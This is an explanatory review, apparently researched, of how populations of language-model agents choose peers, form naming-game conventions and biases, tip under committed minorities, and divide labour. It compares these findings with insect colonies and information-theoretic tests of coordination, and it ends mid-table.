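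The models tended to settle on one peer, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and keep using it. They also settled on one peer when both were right half the time, so heavy use of a peer was no evidence that it was better. Their larger mistake was to stop testing the other peer. Choosing the worse peer is partly understandable, because it would have the better record about a fifth of the time even after each peer had answered 25 questions.

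A standard remedy is to add a bonus to each peer's success rate, with larger bonuses for peers with fewer trials. In a version with success rates of 60% and 40%, a small Qwen model still favoured the worse peer at the end of half its runs. This share fell to 23% when the prompt included the formula for the bonus, and to zero when a calculator supplied the scores.

Outside such controlled settings, concentration is harder to interpret. When four different models worked together on science questions, GPT-5 consulted a small Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions. Choi and colleagues describe this as fixing on an apparently arbitrary early favourite, but ability might explain the choice, because Qwen was the most accurate of the other three models when working alone (35%, compared with 28% and 10%). In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents also concentrated on a few peers, but the peers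 were always listed in the same order, so the preference can't be attributed solely to learning which peers were more skilled.

*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) varied both reputation and usefulness. Six copies of a model worked on each question. Two always received the relevant evidence and the other four received distracting text, but none knew which copies had the evidence. Over 40 questions, a selection program learned which copies had been helpful. It started the next 40 with its correct records, with no records, or with records shuffled among the copies.

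Giving agents the correct records, rather than no records, raised the share of choices that went to other evidence holders by 4.9 percentage points for one model and 4.1 for another. Accuracy, measured by word overlap with the right answer, changed by -1.3 and +0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. On one of the two models, agents also chose peers better with the correct records than with shuffled ones, which shows that it mattered whose record was whose. The shuffle was incomplete, since about a third of the evidence holders' records stayed with an evidence holder.

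With a third model, Chu and colleagues moved the evidence to agents that had previously held distracting text, so the agents with good reputations no longer had anything useful to offer. Records helped by 1.4 points less than when the evidence stayed put (95% interval from 3.5 points less to 0.7 points more). Twelve paired runs were too few to tell whether the outdated reputations did harm.

The same approach would work in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks. Halfway through a run, the researchers could swap the language models behind the two types, hide the model names, and leave the roles and accumulated communication unchanged. If agents respond to ability, the weight they give to each type's pitches should change soon after the swap. Total communication would be a poor measure of this change, because even if agents weighted both types equally, about three-quarters of a lead at step 50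 would remain at step 100.

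## Shared conventions and tipping points in populations of language models

A convention is a choice that works because other people make it too, such as driving on the left. Neither side of the road is better, so picking one takes no skill. But when a population of AI agents settles on the same choice without a leader, it can look like a social ability. Researchers use the naming game to study how this happens. Agents meet in random pairs and succeed if both use the same label. Each agent remembers its own encounters and has no information about the rest of the population.

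In the simplest version, every agent keeps a list of labels, which starts empty. The speaker says a random label from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that label, both agents delete all their others. Otherwise the listener adds it. Four agents could reach agreement in six meetings:

| Meeting | Speaker → listener | Label | Lists of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 afterwards |
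|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | Q (invented) | Q / Q / empty / empty |
| 2 | 3 → 4 | M (invented) | Q / Q / M / M |
| 3 | 1 → 3 | Q | Q / Q / M, Q / M |
| 4 | 3 → 2 | Q (by chance) | Q / Q / Q / M |
| 5 | 2 → 4 | Q | Q / Q / Q / M, Q |
| 6 | 4 → 1 | Q (by chance) | Q / Q / Q / Q |

The labels are tied after the second meeting. In the fourth meeting, agent 3 happens to say Q, and from then on three of the four agents can only say Q. If agent 3 had said M, the labels would have stayed tied.

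*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) derives equations for large populations with two labels, and they show the same feedback. If 45% of agents know only Q, 35% know only M and 20% know both, Q leads by 10 percentage points. Over one population round (as many meetings as there are agents), this gap grows by its own size times the share of agents that know both, which is 10 × 0.2, or about two percentage points. A larger gap grows faster, and even a very small lead is enough to break a tie.

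### Language models as players

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced these simple agents with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025. The prompt describes a game in which two players pick a letter at the same time. Each player gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. The prompt lists the agent's last five games but never mentions a population.

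Most populations consisted of 24 copies of one model choosing among ten letters. One shared letter became dominant within 15 population rounds with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but took longer with the older Llama 2. Llama 3 agents also reached consensus in populations of up to 200, and when choosing from the whole alphabet.

In the City St George's press release *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, Baronchelli said that AI "negotiates, aligns, and sometimes disagrees over shared behaviours, just like us". But the study's theoretical comparison, a simple naming game in which agents only add and delete labels, produced a similar rise in successful matches. The consensus therefore shows that the models respond to past matches, but not that they understand conventions.

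Agents may even agree without influencing each other. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), several models played the game, and six reached a convention at the earliest point the study could detect one. For the five whose full records survive, the first twenty interactions were all matches on the first name in the list. Agents that had never met would have matched just as well. Testing each agent alone with an empty memory would expose this, because they would all give the same answer.

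### Are the labels interchangeable?

If the labels are interchangeable, each should win equally often across replays. Suppose two labels compete in 20 replays and one wins 15. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of winners, and 21,700 of them give that label at least 15 wins, a probability of 0.021. The other label was just as likely to win at least 15, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.04. With 14 wins it would be 0.12.

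Twenty replays can easily miss a moderate bias. A label with a 60% chance of winning each replay would win 15 or more of them only about 13% of the time. Testing many pairs can also make chance look like bias. With ten pairs of interchangeable labels, there is about a one in three chance that at least one pair will split 15–5 or more unevenly.

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran 40 replays per model with the letters Q and M. M won all 40 with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 with Llama 2, which is far beyond chance. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, M won 26 (p ≈ 0.08). In another test, Llama 3 agents chose F over J in 24 of 40 replays (p ≈ 0.27). The researchers also count the last two results as collective biases, but 40 replays are too few to establish that.

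The bias is surprising because single agents showed no clear preference at first. With an empty memory, Llama 3 picked M in 2,435 of 5,000 trials. The preference appears once an agent has a mixed history. Llama 3.1 chose M 85% of the time after it had played M against Q and then Q against M. When the two letters were swapped throughout that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the labels alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. Feedback then amplifies the difference, since agents that favour M make M more common in everyone's memory.

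The bias is therefore present in single agents, but a test with an empty memory misses it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used this by recording how likely a single model was to choose each of two words in every possible memory state (1,365 states for a memory of five games). Populations simulated from these probabilities behaved much like populations of live models.

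This method took little enough compute to allow 1,000 runs per condition, covering four models and eleven word pairs. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed a model's initial preference, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same initial tendencies, but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

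Larger populations also made the outcome more predictable. For one pair of words, the favoured word won 63% of runs in the smallest GPT-4o populations shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the populations grew. In a large group, chance events mostly cancel out, so even a slight preference can decide every run.

Label order and training data could both cause such preferences. If every agent saw Q first and tended to pick the first option, Q would start with an advantage. Flint Ashery and colleagues ruled out this order effect by shuffling the list for every agent at every interaction. Training data is harder to rule out, because letters differ in how often they appear in text and what they appear with. When choosing from the whole alphabet, single Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did populations of them.

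The researchers also tried random six-character strings, selected so that agents had no initial preference between them, and populations still developed favourites. Familiar letters therefore can't be the whole cause. The later training that teaches a model to follow instructions can't be the whole cause either, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training favoured one of two random strings after a single interaction, choosing it 63% of the time.

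### Committed minorities

A committed minority is a group of agents that always use the same label, whatever the others do. Each time one of them meets another agent, its label enters that agent's memory. If there are enough committed agents, the rest of the population switches to their label. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates that put this critical mass between 10% and 40% of the population, and an experiment with people that supports 25%.

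They started populations with everyone agreed on one letter and then added agents committed to the other. The table shows how many it took to overturn each convention:

| Model | Population | Replays won by M (of 40) | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 40 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 26 | 5 | 5 |
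| Llama 2 | 24 | 36 | 16 | 11 |

Where M usually won the replays, it was also harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Overturning M in a Llama 2 population took 16 committed agents out of 24, a majority.

The differences between models are less certain. The Llama 3 experiments used a larger population, a shorter memory and three runs per condition, compared with ten for the other models. For the other three models, the switch also had to happen within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded given more time. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, six committed agents in a population of 24 overturned a convention after 162 interactions.

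Resistance to changing labels may also help explain which models lead mixed groups. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games that mixed models within each of seven families, and the stronger model's label took over. The proposed explanation is that larger models stick more firmly to whichever label is most common in their memory. Neither label is correct, so this influence can't come from being right more often. A committed agent, which never changes its label, is the extreme case and needs no intelligence to have this influence.

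### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the original study's code makes agents keep only the last label they matched on, so further matches on that label become more likely by construction. They also argued that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games, and that the models may be repeating known results. When they showed the game's rules to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted that the whole group would converge.

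Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended the deletion of labels as a standard part of the naming game in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Deletion acts only within pairs, and different pairs can settle on different labels, so agreement across the population still needs explaining. They also asked the models how many opponents they faced, and the models always answered one. A model that believed this and stuck to its first successful label would hinder wider agreement. A population repeating a memorized outcome would not switch when a committed minority appeared.

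The reply makes it unlikely that the models were following a script for the whole population. They may still have learned from their training data to repeat what works and otherwise copy their partner. But the source of these rules matters little to the group's dynamics, since the simple naming game reaches consensus with rules a programmer wrote. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a newly invented game, which would show whether they can work out how to coordinate without having read about it.

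### Group size and model ability

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that more capable models could reach agreement in larger groups. In their experiment, which was not a naming game, one agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's current opinions, labelled k or z, and chose its own. The program randomly swapped the two labels between steps to cancel out any preference for a letter.

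For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing k followed the formula ½[tanh(βm) + 1]. Here m is the share of agents holding k minus the share holding z, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60% hold k, then m is 0.2. An agent with β = 2 then chooses k 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, it chooses k 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. The boundary between growing and shrinking is β = 1, but reaching full agreement in a reasonable time requires a higher β, about half the natural logarithm of the group's size.

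For most models, β fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents. The limit rose roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers compared this relationship to the link between brain structure and group size in primates.

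Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested a simpler explanation, that some models have trouble spotting a slim majority in a long list. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the number of supporters on each side, β stopped falling and the size limit disappeared. This is strong evidence that the problem lies in counting the supporters in the list.

However, Itkin also found that GPT-4o did equally well at all group sizes when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common. It could evidently read a long list when asked to, but did so less reliably when choosing an opinion. De Marzo and colleagues had also found that list length had little effect on simple counting. The link with MMLU may therefore reflect a real difference in how models use a list, which wouldn't require a special social ability.

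The size limit isn't general either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500, and β tended to stay level or rise slightly with size. But in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), agents tried to agree on a number by exchanging messages, and agreement was unreliable even when every agent was honest. It became less reliable in larger groups, mostly because the agents ran out of time or stalled. Success at a naming game is therefore a poor predictor of success at other kinds of agreement.

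### Testing for a phase transition

Researchers often describe these switches as phase transitions. A steep curve at one population size is weak evidence of a phase transition, because gradual processes can also produce steep curves that don't get steeper as the population grows.

The formula with β also describes a textbook model of a magnet, in which each atom responds to the average direction of all the others. Order develops over a range of β near 1 that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of atoms. If researchers multiply the distance from β = 1 by √N and the degree of order by N^(1/4), the curves for different large sizes should overlap. Physicists call this a data collapse, and the general method finite-size scaling.

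A claimed transition can fail such tests. *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) examined a model in which residents move if too few of their neighbours are like them. As the simulated city grew, the claimed transition became broader instead of sharper. The study also calculated the Binder cumulant, which measures how the degree of order varies. Its curves for different city sizes should cross at a transition, but they never did.

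Some transitions also show hysteresis, which means that the switching point depends on the direction of change. An experimenter could add committed agents one by one until a population switched from M to Q, then remove them one by one. With hysteresis, Q would survive with well below the number of committed agents it took to establish it. The experimenter should repeat the test more slowly, because a population that is merely slow to respond can look the same. A transition can also occur without hysteresis, as it does in the magnet when β passes through 1.

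The published claims about language models meet these standards only in part. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested tipping at one population size per model. Their Claude results suggest hysteresis, because a population that began with M kept it despite four agents committed to Q, while one that began with Q would presumably have kept Q. But they did not add and then remove committed agents. Flint and colleagues varied population size widely, but they measured which word the population adopted and how quickly, not how many committed agents it took to overturn a convention.

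De Marzo and colleagues found that different models' response curves collapse onto one another at a single group size. This shows that the models follow the same formula, but not that a transition sharpens as groups grow. Itkin argues that a collapse across group sizes would be the wrong test, because β changes with the length of the list.

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied finite-size scaling to agents on a grid, measuring how quickly the peak in the group's fluctuations grew with the grid's width. In the standard grid model of a magnet, the peak grows as the width to the power 1.75. Phi-4-mini matched this exponent, but Llama 3.1 8B (1.02) and Mistral 7B (2.01) did not.

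De Nobili and colleagues' equations predict a transition in the naming game itself. Suppose listeners who already know the speaker's label act on the match only with probability π. Undecided agents adopt Q after matches with agents that know only Q, at a rate proportional to 3π/2, while undecided speakers who say M make Q's supporters undecided at a rate proportional to 1/2. A lead grows only if 3π/2 exceeds 1/2, so the threshold is π = 1/3. The agents only need to store a list of labels and make random choices, yet a large enough population of them has a real phase transition.

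De Nobili and colleagues found no such breakdown when the listeners were language models. At the highest temperature, which makes outputs most random, Phi-3 acted on only about 30% of matches but still reached consensus. The populations, of at most 150, may have been too small to show the transition clearly. The prompt may also have affected the rates. It asked, "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the proposed word, and the program counted "yes" as a match, even though "no" would be the sensible answer for a word already on the list.

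## Division of labour among identical agents

In the naming game, feedback makes the members of a population more alike, but it can also make identical agents differ from one another. The result may look like a team in which everyone does what they are best at. Biologists who study insect colonies have a simple model of how such differences arise, and they have tested whether specialist insects really are better at their jobs.

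### Workers with changing thresholds

In 1998, Guy Theraulaz, Eric Bonabeau and Jean-Louis Deneubourg published a model in which insects that start out identical come to specialize. Each task has a stimulus, s, that grows while the task goes undone, as when hungry larvae beg for food. Each worker has a threshold, θ, for each task, and an idle worker takes up the task with probability s²/(s² + θ²). This probability is 50% when the stimulus equals the threshold, 80% when it is twice the threshold and 20% when it is half.

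A worker's threshold for a task falls by a fixed amount per unit of time while it works on that task and rises while it doesn't, within set limits. The stimulus for the task falls when many workers act on it, which counters this positive feedback and makes them less likely to all take up the same task.

Suppose two identical workers, A and B, face one task and decide afresh in each round whether to act. The stimulus and both thresholds start at 10. The stimulus rises by 4 each round and falls by 4 for each worker that acts. Acting lowers a worker's threshold by 2 and idleness raises it by 2, between limits of 1 and 20. One possible run goes as follows:

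| Round | Stimulus | Thresholds of A and B | Chances that A and B act | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10, 10 | 50%, 50% | A (by chance) |
| 2 | 10 | 8, 12 | 61%, 41% | A |
| 3 | 10 | 6, 14 | 74%, 34% | A |
| 4 | 10 | 4, 16 | 86%, 28% | Both |
| 5 | 6 | 2, 14 | 90%, 16% | A |
| 6 | 6 | 1, 16 | 97%, 12% | A |

By the sixth round, A is about eight times as likely to act as B. B's threshold fell when it acted in the fourth round, but the stimulus fell by more, so B's chance of acting dropped from 28% to 16%. If B had happened to act first, it could just as easily have become the specialist.

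A is no better at the task than B, since each act reduces the stimulus by 4 whoever performs it. The threshold affects only how willing a worker is to start.

### Do specialist ants work faster?

Real workers might also improve with practice, which this model leaves out. Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, looked for this effect in *Temnothorax albipennis*, a species whose workers don't come in distinct physical types. Dornhaus marked 1,142 ants from 11 colonies and filmed four tasks: carrying brood to a new nest, fetching honey solution, fetching dead flies, and collecting sand grains to build a wall. Dornhaus measured an ant's specialization in a task as the share of its trips spent on that task, and its efficiency as the average duration of its first two trips.

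Within each colony, specialists were no faster than other ants at carrying brood, fetching honey or fetching flies, and they were slower at collecting sand grains. Specialization explained 13% of the variation in speed rankings for sand collection in large colonies and 15% in small ones.

The ants differed in speed, with brood trips taking from 100 to 4,363 seconds, but the fastest ants in a colony didn't do more of the work. Specialists often did most of it, regardless of their speed. Ants that started a task sooner, as ants with low thresholds presumably would, weren't consistently faster at it.

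Two trips give a noisy measure of efficiency. For brood carrying, an ant's rank on its first trip explained only 19% of the variation in ranks on the second. Roughly correcting for this noise would raise the variation that specialization explains from about 1% to just under 2%, so the link is probably weak even after allowing for noise. The evidence is weaker for the other tasks, which fewer ants performed. Trip times also don't account for differences in load size or watchfulness for predators, though Dornhaus considered it unlikely that these made up for such large differences in speed.

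The title of a paper on wasp colonies reports an even worse result for specialists: *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*. Specialization might still help a colony in other ways, such as by reducing the time workers lose when switching tasks.

### What a lock-in score measures

Language-model agents can settle into habits of work too. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural society of 18 agents for 30 rounds. Twelve agents were split between two clans, and six had no family. Each round, the agents discussed who should do what, then each divided its labour among three resources. Each community pooled its output and shared it out according to its members' preferences.

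Ji and colleagues measured specialization with a lock-in score. It reached 0.972 when all agents started with the same skills and 0.985 when the three groups started with complementary skills, with each group strongest at a different resource. They conclude that a stable division of labour emerged without central coordination.

The score is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, which equals 1 when the lists are in the same proportions. In one passage of the paper, the lists are an agent's skills and its preferences. In another, they are its skills and how it divides its labour. Neither version compares one agent with another. If all 18 agents were equally skilled at everything and split their time equally among the resources, each would score 1 on the second version, even though there would be no division of labour.

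The simulation also makes an agent's skills match its division of labour more closely over time. After each round, it adds the share of labour an agent spent on a resource to the agent's skill at that resource. Suppose an agent prefers the three resources in the proportions 60:30:10, always divides its labour that way, and starts with a skill of 2 in each. After 30 rounds, its skills are 20, 11 and 5, and its score has risen from 0.85 to 0.997 on either version. If every agent did the same, they would all score 0.997.

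When agents start with the same skills, a high score therefore shows that they kept to steady habits, but not that they took different roles or that ability determined who did what. The small gap between 0.972 and 0.985 does little to settle either question, because agents with complementary skills start with their specialties.

Ji and colleagues also ran a version without the agents' modules for emotion, moral judgement and social identity. With DeepSeek-V3, lock-in late in the run was 0.979 without these modules and 0.971 with them. They infer that stable specialization comes largely from the language models themselves. But the stripped-down version kept the rule that skill grows with practice, which could produce the high scores on its own. A suitable null model would replace the language models with agents that each pick a random division of labour at the start and never change it.

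Measuring a division of labour requires comparing the agents. For example, researchers could ask how much better an observer can guess which task was done after learning who did it. The improvement is zero if every agent splits its time in the same way, however stable the split. (Moltbook's role clusters were likewise stable without establishing that agents specialized.)

Some agents may still have become more productive specialists. Output per unit of labour grows with the logarithm of 1 plus skill, so the agent in the example is eventually 70% more productive at its main resource than at its least practised one. That advantage is real within the simulation, but it consists entirely of a stored number, so copying the number to another agent would transfer all of it.

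### Agents tested alone

The best example of a solo test is in Mao and Perrault's *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026). They trained small language models to play cooperative video games. The agents in a team shared one unchanging base model, and each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Every agent received the team's total score as its reward, and no prompt assigned roles.

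In Overcooked, two cooks put onions in a pot, cook soup and deliver it. In one layout, each cook's half of the kitchen contains everything needed to make soup. The trained team averaged 6.80 deliveries per episode, compared with 0.20 for an untrained team choosing from similar sets of actions. But the cooks never handed anything to each other, and one of them chose to wait 72% of the time. When the researchers put each cook in the kitchen alone, one made four deliveries and the other made two.

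Mao and Perrault describe this as one agent working while its partner idles. The partner may have contributed too, because the team's score of 6.80 is well above four and close to the two solo scores combined. Either way, two cooks working independently could have reached that score, so it overstated their cooperation.

In a second layout, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. The trained team averaged 7.57 deliveries, and the same agents made none when alone. No agent could deliver soup alone in this layout, however skilled, so the solo result confirms that every team delivery required a hand-off. The evidence that training produced the ability to coordinate is that an untrained team also made no deliveries. Pairing cooks from different training runs would show whether they had learned to work with any competent partner or only with the one they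 trained with.

In another game, Cleanup, seven agents share an orchard where apples grow back only while a nearby river is clean enough. Eating apples adds to the team's score, but cleaning adds nothing directly. In the training run where the researchers checked the agents' roles, three agents ate apples, three cleaned the river and ate none, and one barely moved.

Feedback during training can explain how such roles arise. The method runs several episodes and reinforces what each agent did in the better ones. An agent that happened to clean in a good episode becomes more likely to clean again, so random differences at the start may decide who becomes a cleaner. The division of labour is still useful, because the team runs out of apples if nobody cleans. The roles were checked in only one run, so we don't know whether the same agents would become cleaners in another.

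### Deleting the role instructions

Developers often assign roles instead of waiting for them to emerge. In a common design, a Planner breaks a problem into steps, an Executor carries them out and a Reviewer checks the answer. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested what the role instructions contribute by removing them. The same language model played all three agents. In the role-free team, each agent received an identical prompt to continue the work and give its current best answer. The order of turns and the limit on model calls stayed the same.

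The role instructions created specialization. All three agents gave their own final answers in at most 12% of first rounds of discussion with roles, compared with at least 84.6% without them. Most of the change came from the Planner, whose role prompt forbids it to state a final answer.

Specialization did not improve the accuracy of the team's first submitted answer. On competition mathematics problems, Gemma 4's first answer was correct 80.2% of the time with or without roles. Llama 3.3 scored about 31% both ways, and gpt-oss scored higher without roles (76.3%) than with them (71.3%).

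The teams differed more in how often they corrected a wrong first answer. An evaluator that knew the correct answer judged each submission and gave a hint if it was wrong. In up to six rounds of discussion, Gemma 4's role-free team corrected 60.9% of its wrong first answers, while the team with roles corrected 22.2%. Final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them. The role-free team also corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers in the other four combinations of model and benchmark.

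The Reviewer seems to explain much of this gap, because the team could submit an answer only if the Reviewer approved it. After a wrong first answer, Gemma 4's team with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers per problem, counting the first, while the team without roles submitted 3.20. In 84 of its 316 failed first attempts, the team with roles never submitted anything, so the researchers graded its last answer when the rounds ran out.

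Yang and colleagues then kept the role prompts but submitted the team's answer after every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 problems, Gemma 4's recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, close to the role-free team's 54.9% on the same problems. This was an exploratory run with one model. Extra submissions were also unusually valuable because the evaluator had the correct answer. Where feedback is hard to get or unreliable, a cautious Reviewer could be an advantage.

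In a further version, the role-free team received no feedback, and its recovery rate fell to 5.1%. The deleted role prompts had contained the slot that delivered the evaluator's feedback, so the drop could come from losing the role instructions, the feedback, or both. Comparing against this team may therefore make the role instructions appear more helpful than they are. A proper null model has to remove the role instructions but keep the feedback.

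### Solo, swap, removal and equal-budget tests

A solo test is a good first test because it can show that an agent doesn't need the group. It should measure how well an agent works separately from how readily it starts. In the threshold model, B would rarely start the task when alone with a weak stimulus, so a test that counted completed work would rate A far higher even though the two work equally well.

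The conditions should also be the same for every agent. Working alone, one Overcooked agent made four deliveries and the other made two, but they were in different halves of the kitchen, so the difference may come from the layout.

Swapping two agents can show whether a difference between them comes from the agents or from their positions. If the cooks trade places and the higher score stays with the same half of the kitchen, the layout explains the difference. If the higher score follows the agent, that agent is better. In Cleanup, researchers could likewise swap the adapters of a cleaner and an eater. If the former cleaner still heads for the river, its role is stored in its weights. If it starts eating apples and the team scores as well as before, its role came from its position in the game.

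*From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* describes an experiment by the biologist E. O. Wilson that comes close to a role swap. In a colony of leafcutter ants, ants with heads around 2.2 millimetres wide cut hard leaves, but those with 1.1-millimetre heads never did. Wilson gave leaves to groups that each contained ants of only one size. The small ants did cut them, but more slowly for their weight than the usual cutters. Here the role matched a real ability that came with body size.

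Swapping agents is uninformative when they differ only in their prompts. If the Planner and the Reviewer run on the same model, exchanging them leaves the team unchanged.

Removing a member tests whether the group depends on it. If A leaves the threshold model after the sixth round, the stimulus climbs until B takes over, with an 88% chance that B acts within five rounds. Real colonies can be less flexible. In *Targeted worker removal reveals a lack of flexibility in brood transport specialisation*, McGregor, Uslu and colleagues (2024) moved the warm spot in the nest to make Florida carpenter ants carry their brood back and forth. Every day for ten days, they removed the ants that had carried brood. Transport slowed, and by the tenth day each of the six colonies failed to move any brood in at least one of the day's two sessions. When the carriers returned, transport resumed.

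A matching control group from each colony lost the same number of ants that had not carried brood, and it kept moving brood. The effect therefore came from losing the carriers, not from having fewer workers. Yet ants that carried brood often were no faster than those that did so occasionally, so a group can depend on a specialist simply because no other member takes up the task.

The last test compares specialists with generalists that have the same resources. Mao and Perrault did this by training all seven Cleanup agents with one shared adapter. With the same amount of practice, this team averaged 0.10 apples, while the team with separate adapters averaged 93.25. In a different apple-picking game that requires no roles, the two designs scored 90.4 and 95.7, so separate adapters don't always give a large advantage.

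The Cleanup result comes from one training run per design. Training failed to find a good generalist team, but one may still exist. A third team had separate adapters but wrote out its own commands instead of choosing from menus. It averaged 59.7 apples without settling into roles, though its scores varied widely.

Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dylan and others in which a team with a Planner, an Executor and a Critic did no better on reasoning problems than a single agent with the same number of model calls.

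An equal budget should cover feedback as well as computation. The teams with and without roles had the same limit on calls, but the role-free team received more verdicts from the evaluator. Yang and colleagues therefore cut off each role-free run once it had received as many verdicts as the team with roles got on the same problem. The difference in recovery then shrank to 0.9 percentage points in favour of roles (95% interval from -1.4 to 3.3). In 507 of the 998 pairs, the team with roles received only one verdict. These pairs had to tie, because the first answer was wrong and the role-free run was cut off before it could try again. In the other 491, the difference was 1.8 points in favour of roles (interval from -2.9 to 6.5).

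## A group guessing game: testing whether agents coordinate

Solo tests are less useful when a task exists only for a group, because an agent working alone is then doing a different task. Another approach is to look for coordination in the record of what the agents did together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried this with a guessing game. Ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1, each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing.

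Riedl's web summary of the study (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, the total is 50, which is too low. If they all then guess 6, the total is 60, which is too high. Agents that all follow the same rule will swing between these two totals, because ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. They can reach 55 if five guess 5 and the other five guess 6.

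A group can succeed without coordinating, because language models' guesses also vary at random. If each of ten agents tossed a coin to choose between 5 and 6, they would split evenly in about 25% of rounds (252 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes) and have a 76% chance of succeeding within five rounds. In 7,150 preliminary games, Riedl found that raising the models' temperature from 0 to 1, which makes their guesses more random, increased the odds of success by about 50%.

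The main experiment tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and advised guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona condition also gave each agent an invented character. The think-about-others condition added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so any evidence of better teamwork has to come from how the groups behaved.

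### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A reliable report of the result carries one bit of information about it, and an unrelated toss carries none.

Two sources can carry information about an outcome in different ways. Suppose the sources are two coins, A and B:

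- If the outcome copies A and has nothing to do with B, then A carries one bit of unique information.
- If A and B always match and the outcome copies them both, the bit is redundant, because either coin is enough.
- If the outcome is "yes" exactly when the coins differ, a rule called exclusive-or, then neither coin alone carries any information. Both together determine the outcome, so the bit is synergistic.

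*Multivariate information measures* (2011) describes synergy as the "bonus information" from knowing two variables together. Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources, A and B, carry about an outcome into four parts: A's unique part, B's unique part, a redundant part and a synergistic part. Researchers can measure what A carries, what B carries and what both carry together, but this gives only three equations for four unknowns, so they need an extra rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the information that the less informative source carries by itself.

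### A score for the whole group

Riedl's main test, the practical criterion, comes from *Reconciling emergences* (2020). It takes the information that a group signal carries about its own next value and subtracts what each member carries about that value:

score = I(group now; group next) - [I(member 1 now; group next) + ... + I(member 10 now; group next)]

Here I stands for mutual information. The group signal is the group's error, which is its total minus the target. Each member's state is its guess minus a tenth of the target. Riedl sorted these values into two levels, high and low. A positive score means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the members' states do when the information from each is added up.

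Redundancy lowers the score. Suppose the group signal carries 1 bit and each of ten members carries the same 0.5 bits. The test subtracts those 0.5 bits ten times, so the score is 1 - 5 = -4. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out synergy. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) adds back the nine surplus copies, which would raise the score in this example to 0.5. In a simulated flock that circled rigidly, this correction raised the average score from -1.39 to 0.66. In schools of ten real fish, it raised the score from -0.01 to 0.98.

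The score can also be positive when the members ignore each other. Suppose two agents each toss a coin to choose 0 or 1, then repeat that guess in the next round. Their total carries 1.5 bits about the next total, because the two totals are equal. Each agent's guess alone carries only 0.5 bits about the next total, so the score is 1.5 - 1 = 0.5. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found that the average position of many randomly moving particles passes the test even when the particles never interact, and that the score falls when they start to interact.

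### Shuffling the record

A score therefore needs a null model for comparison. Riedl shuffled the record of guesses, which serves the same purpose as the neutral shadow in artificial evolution. Different shuffles break different things, as a game with two agents and four rounds shows:

| Version | Agent A | Agent B | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real game | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 11, 11, 11, 11 |
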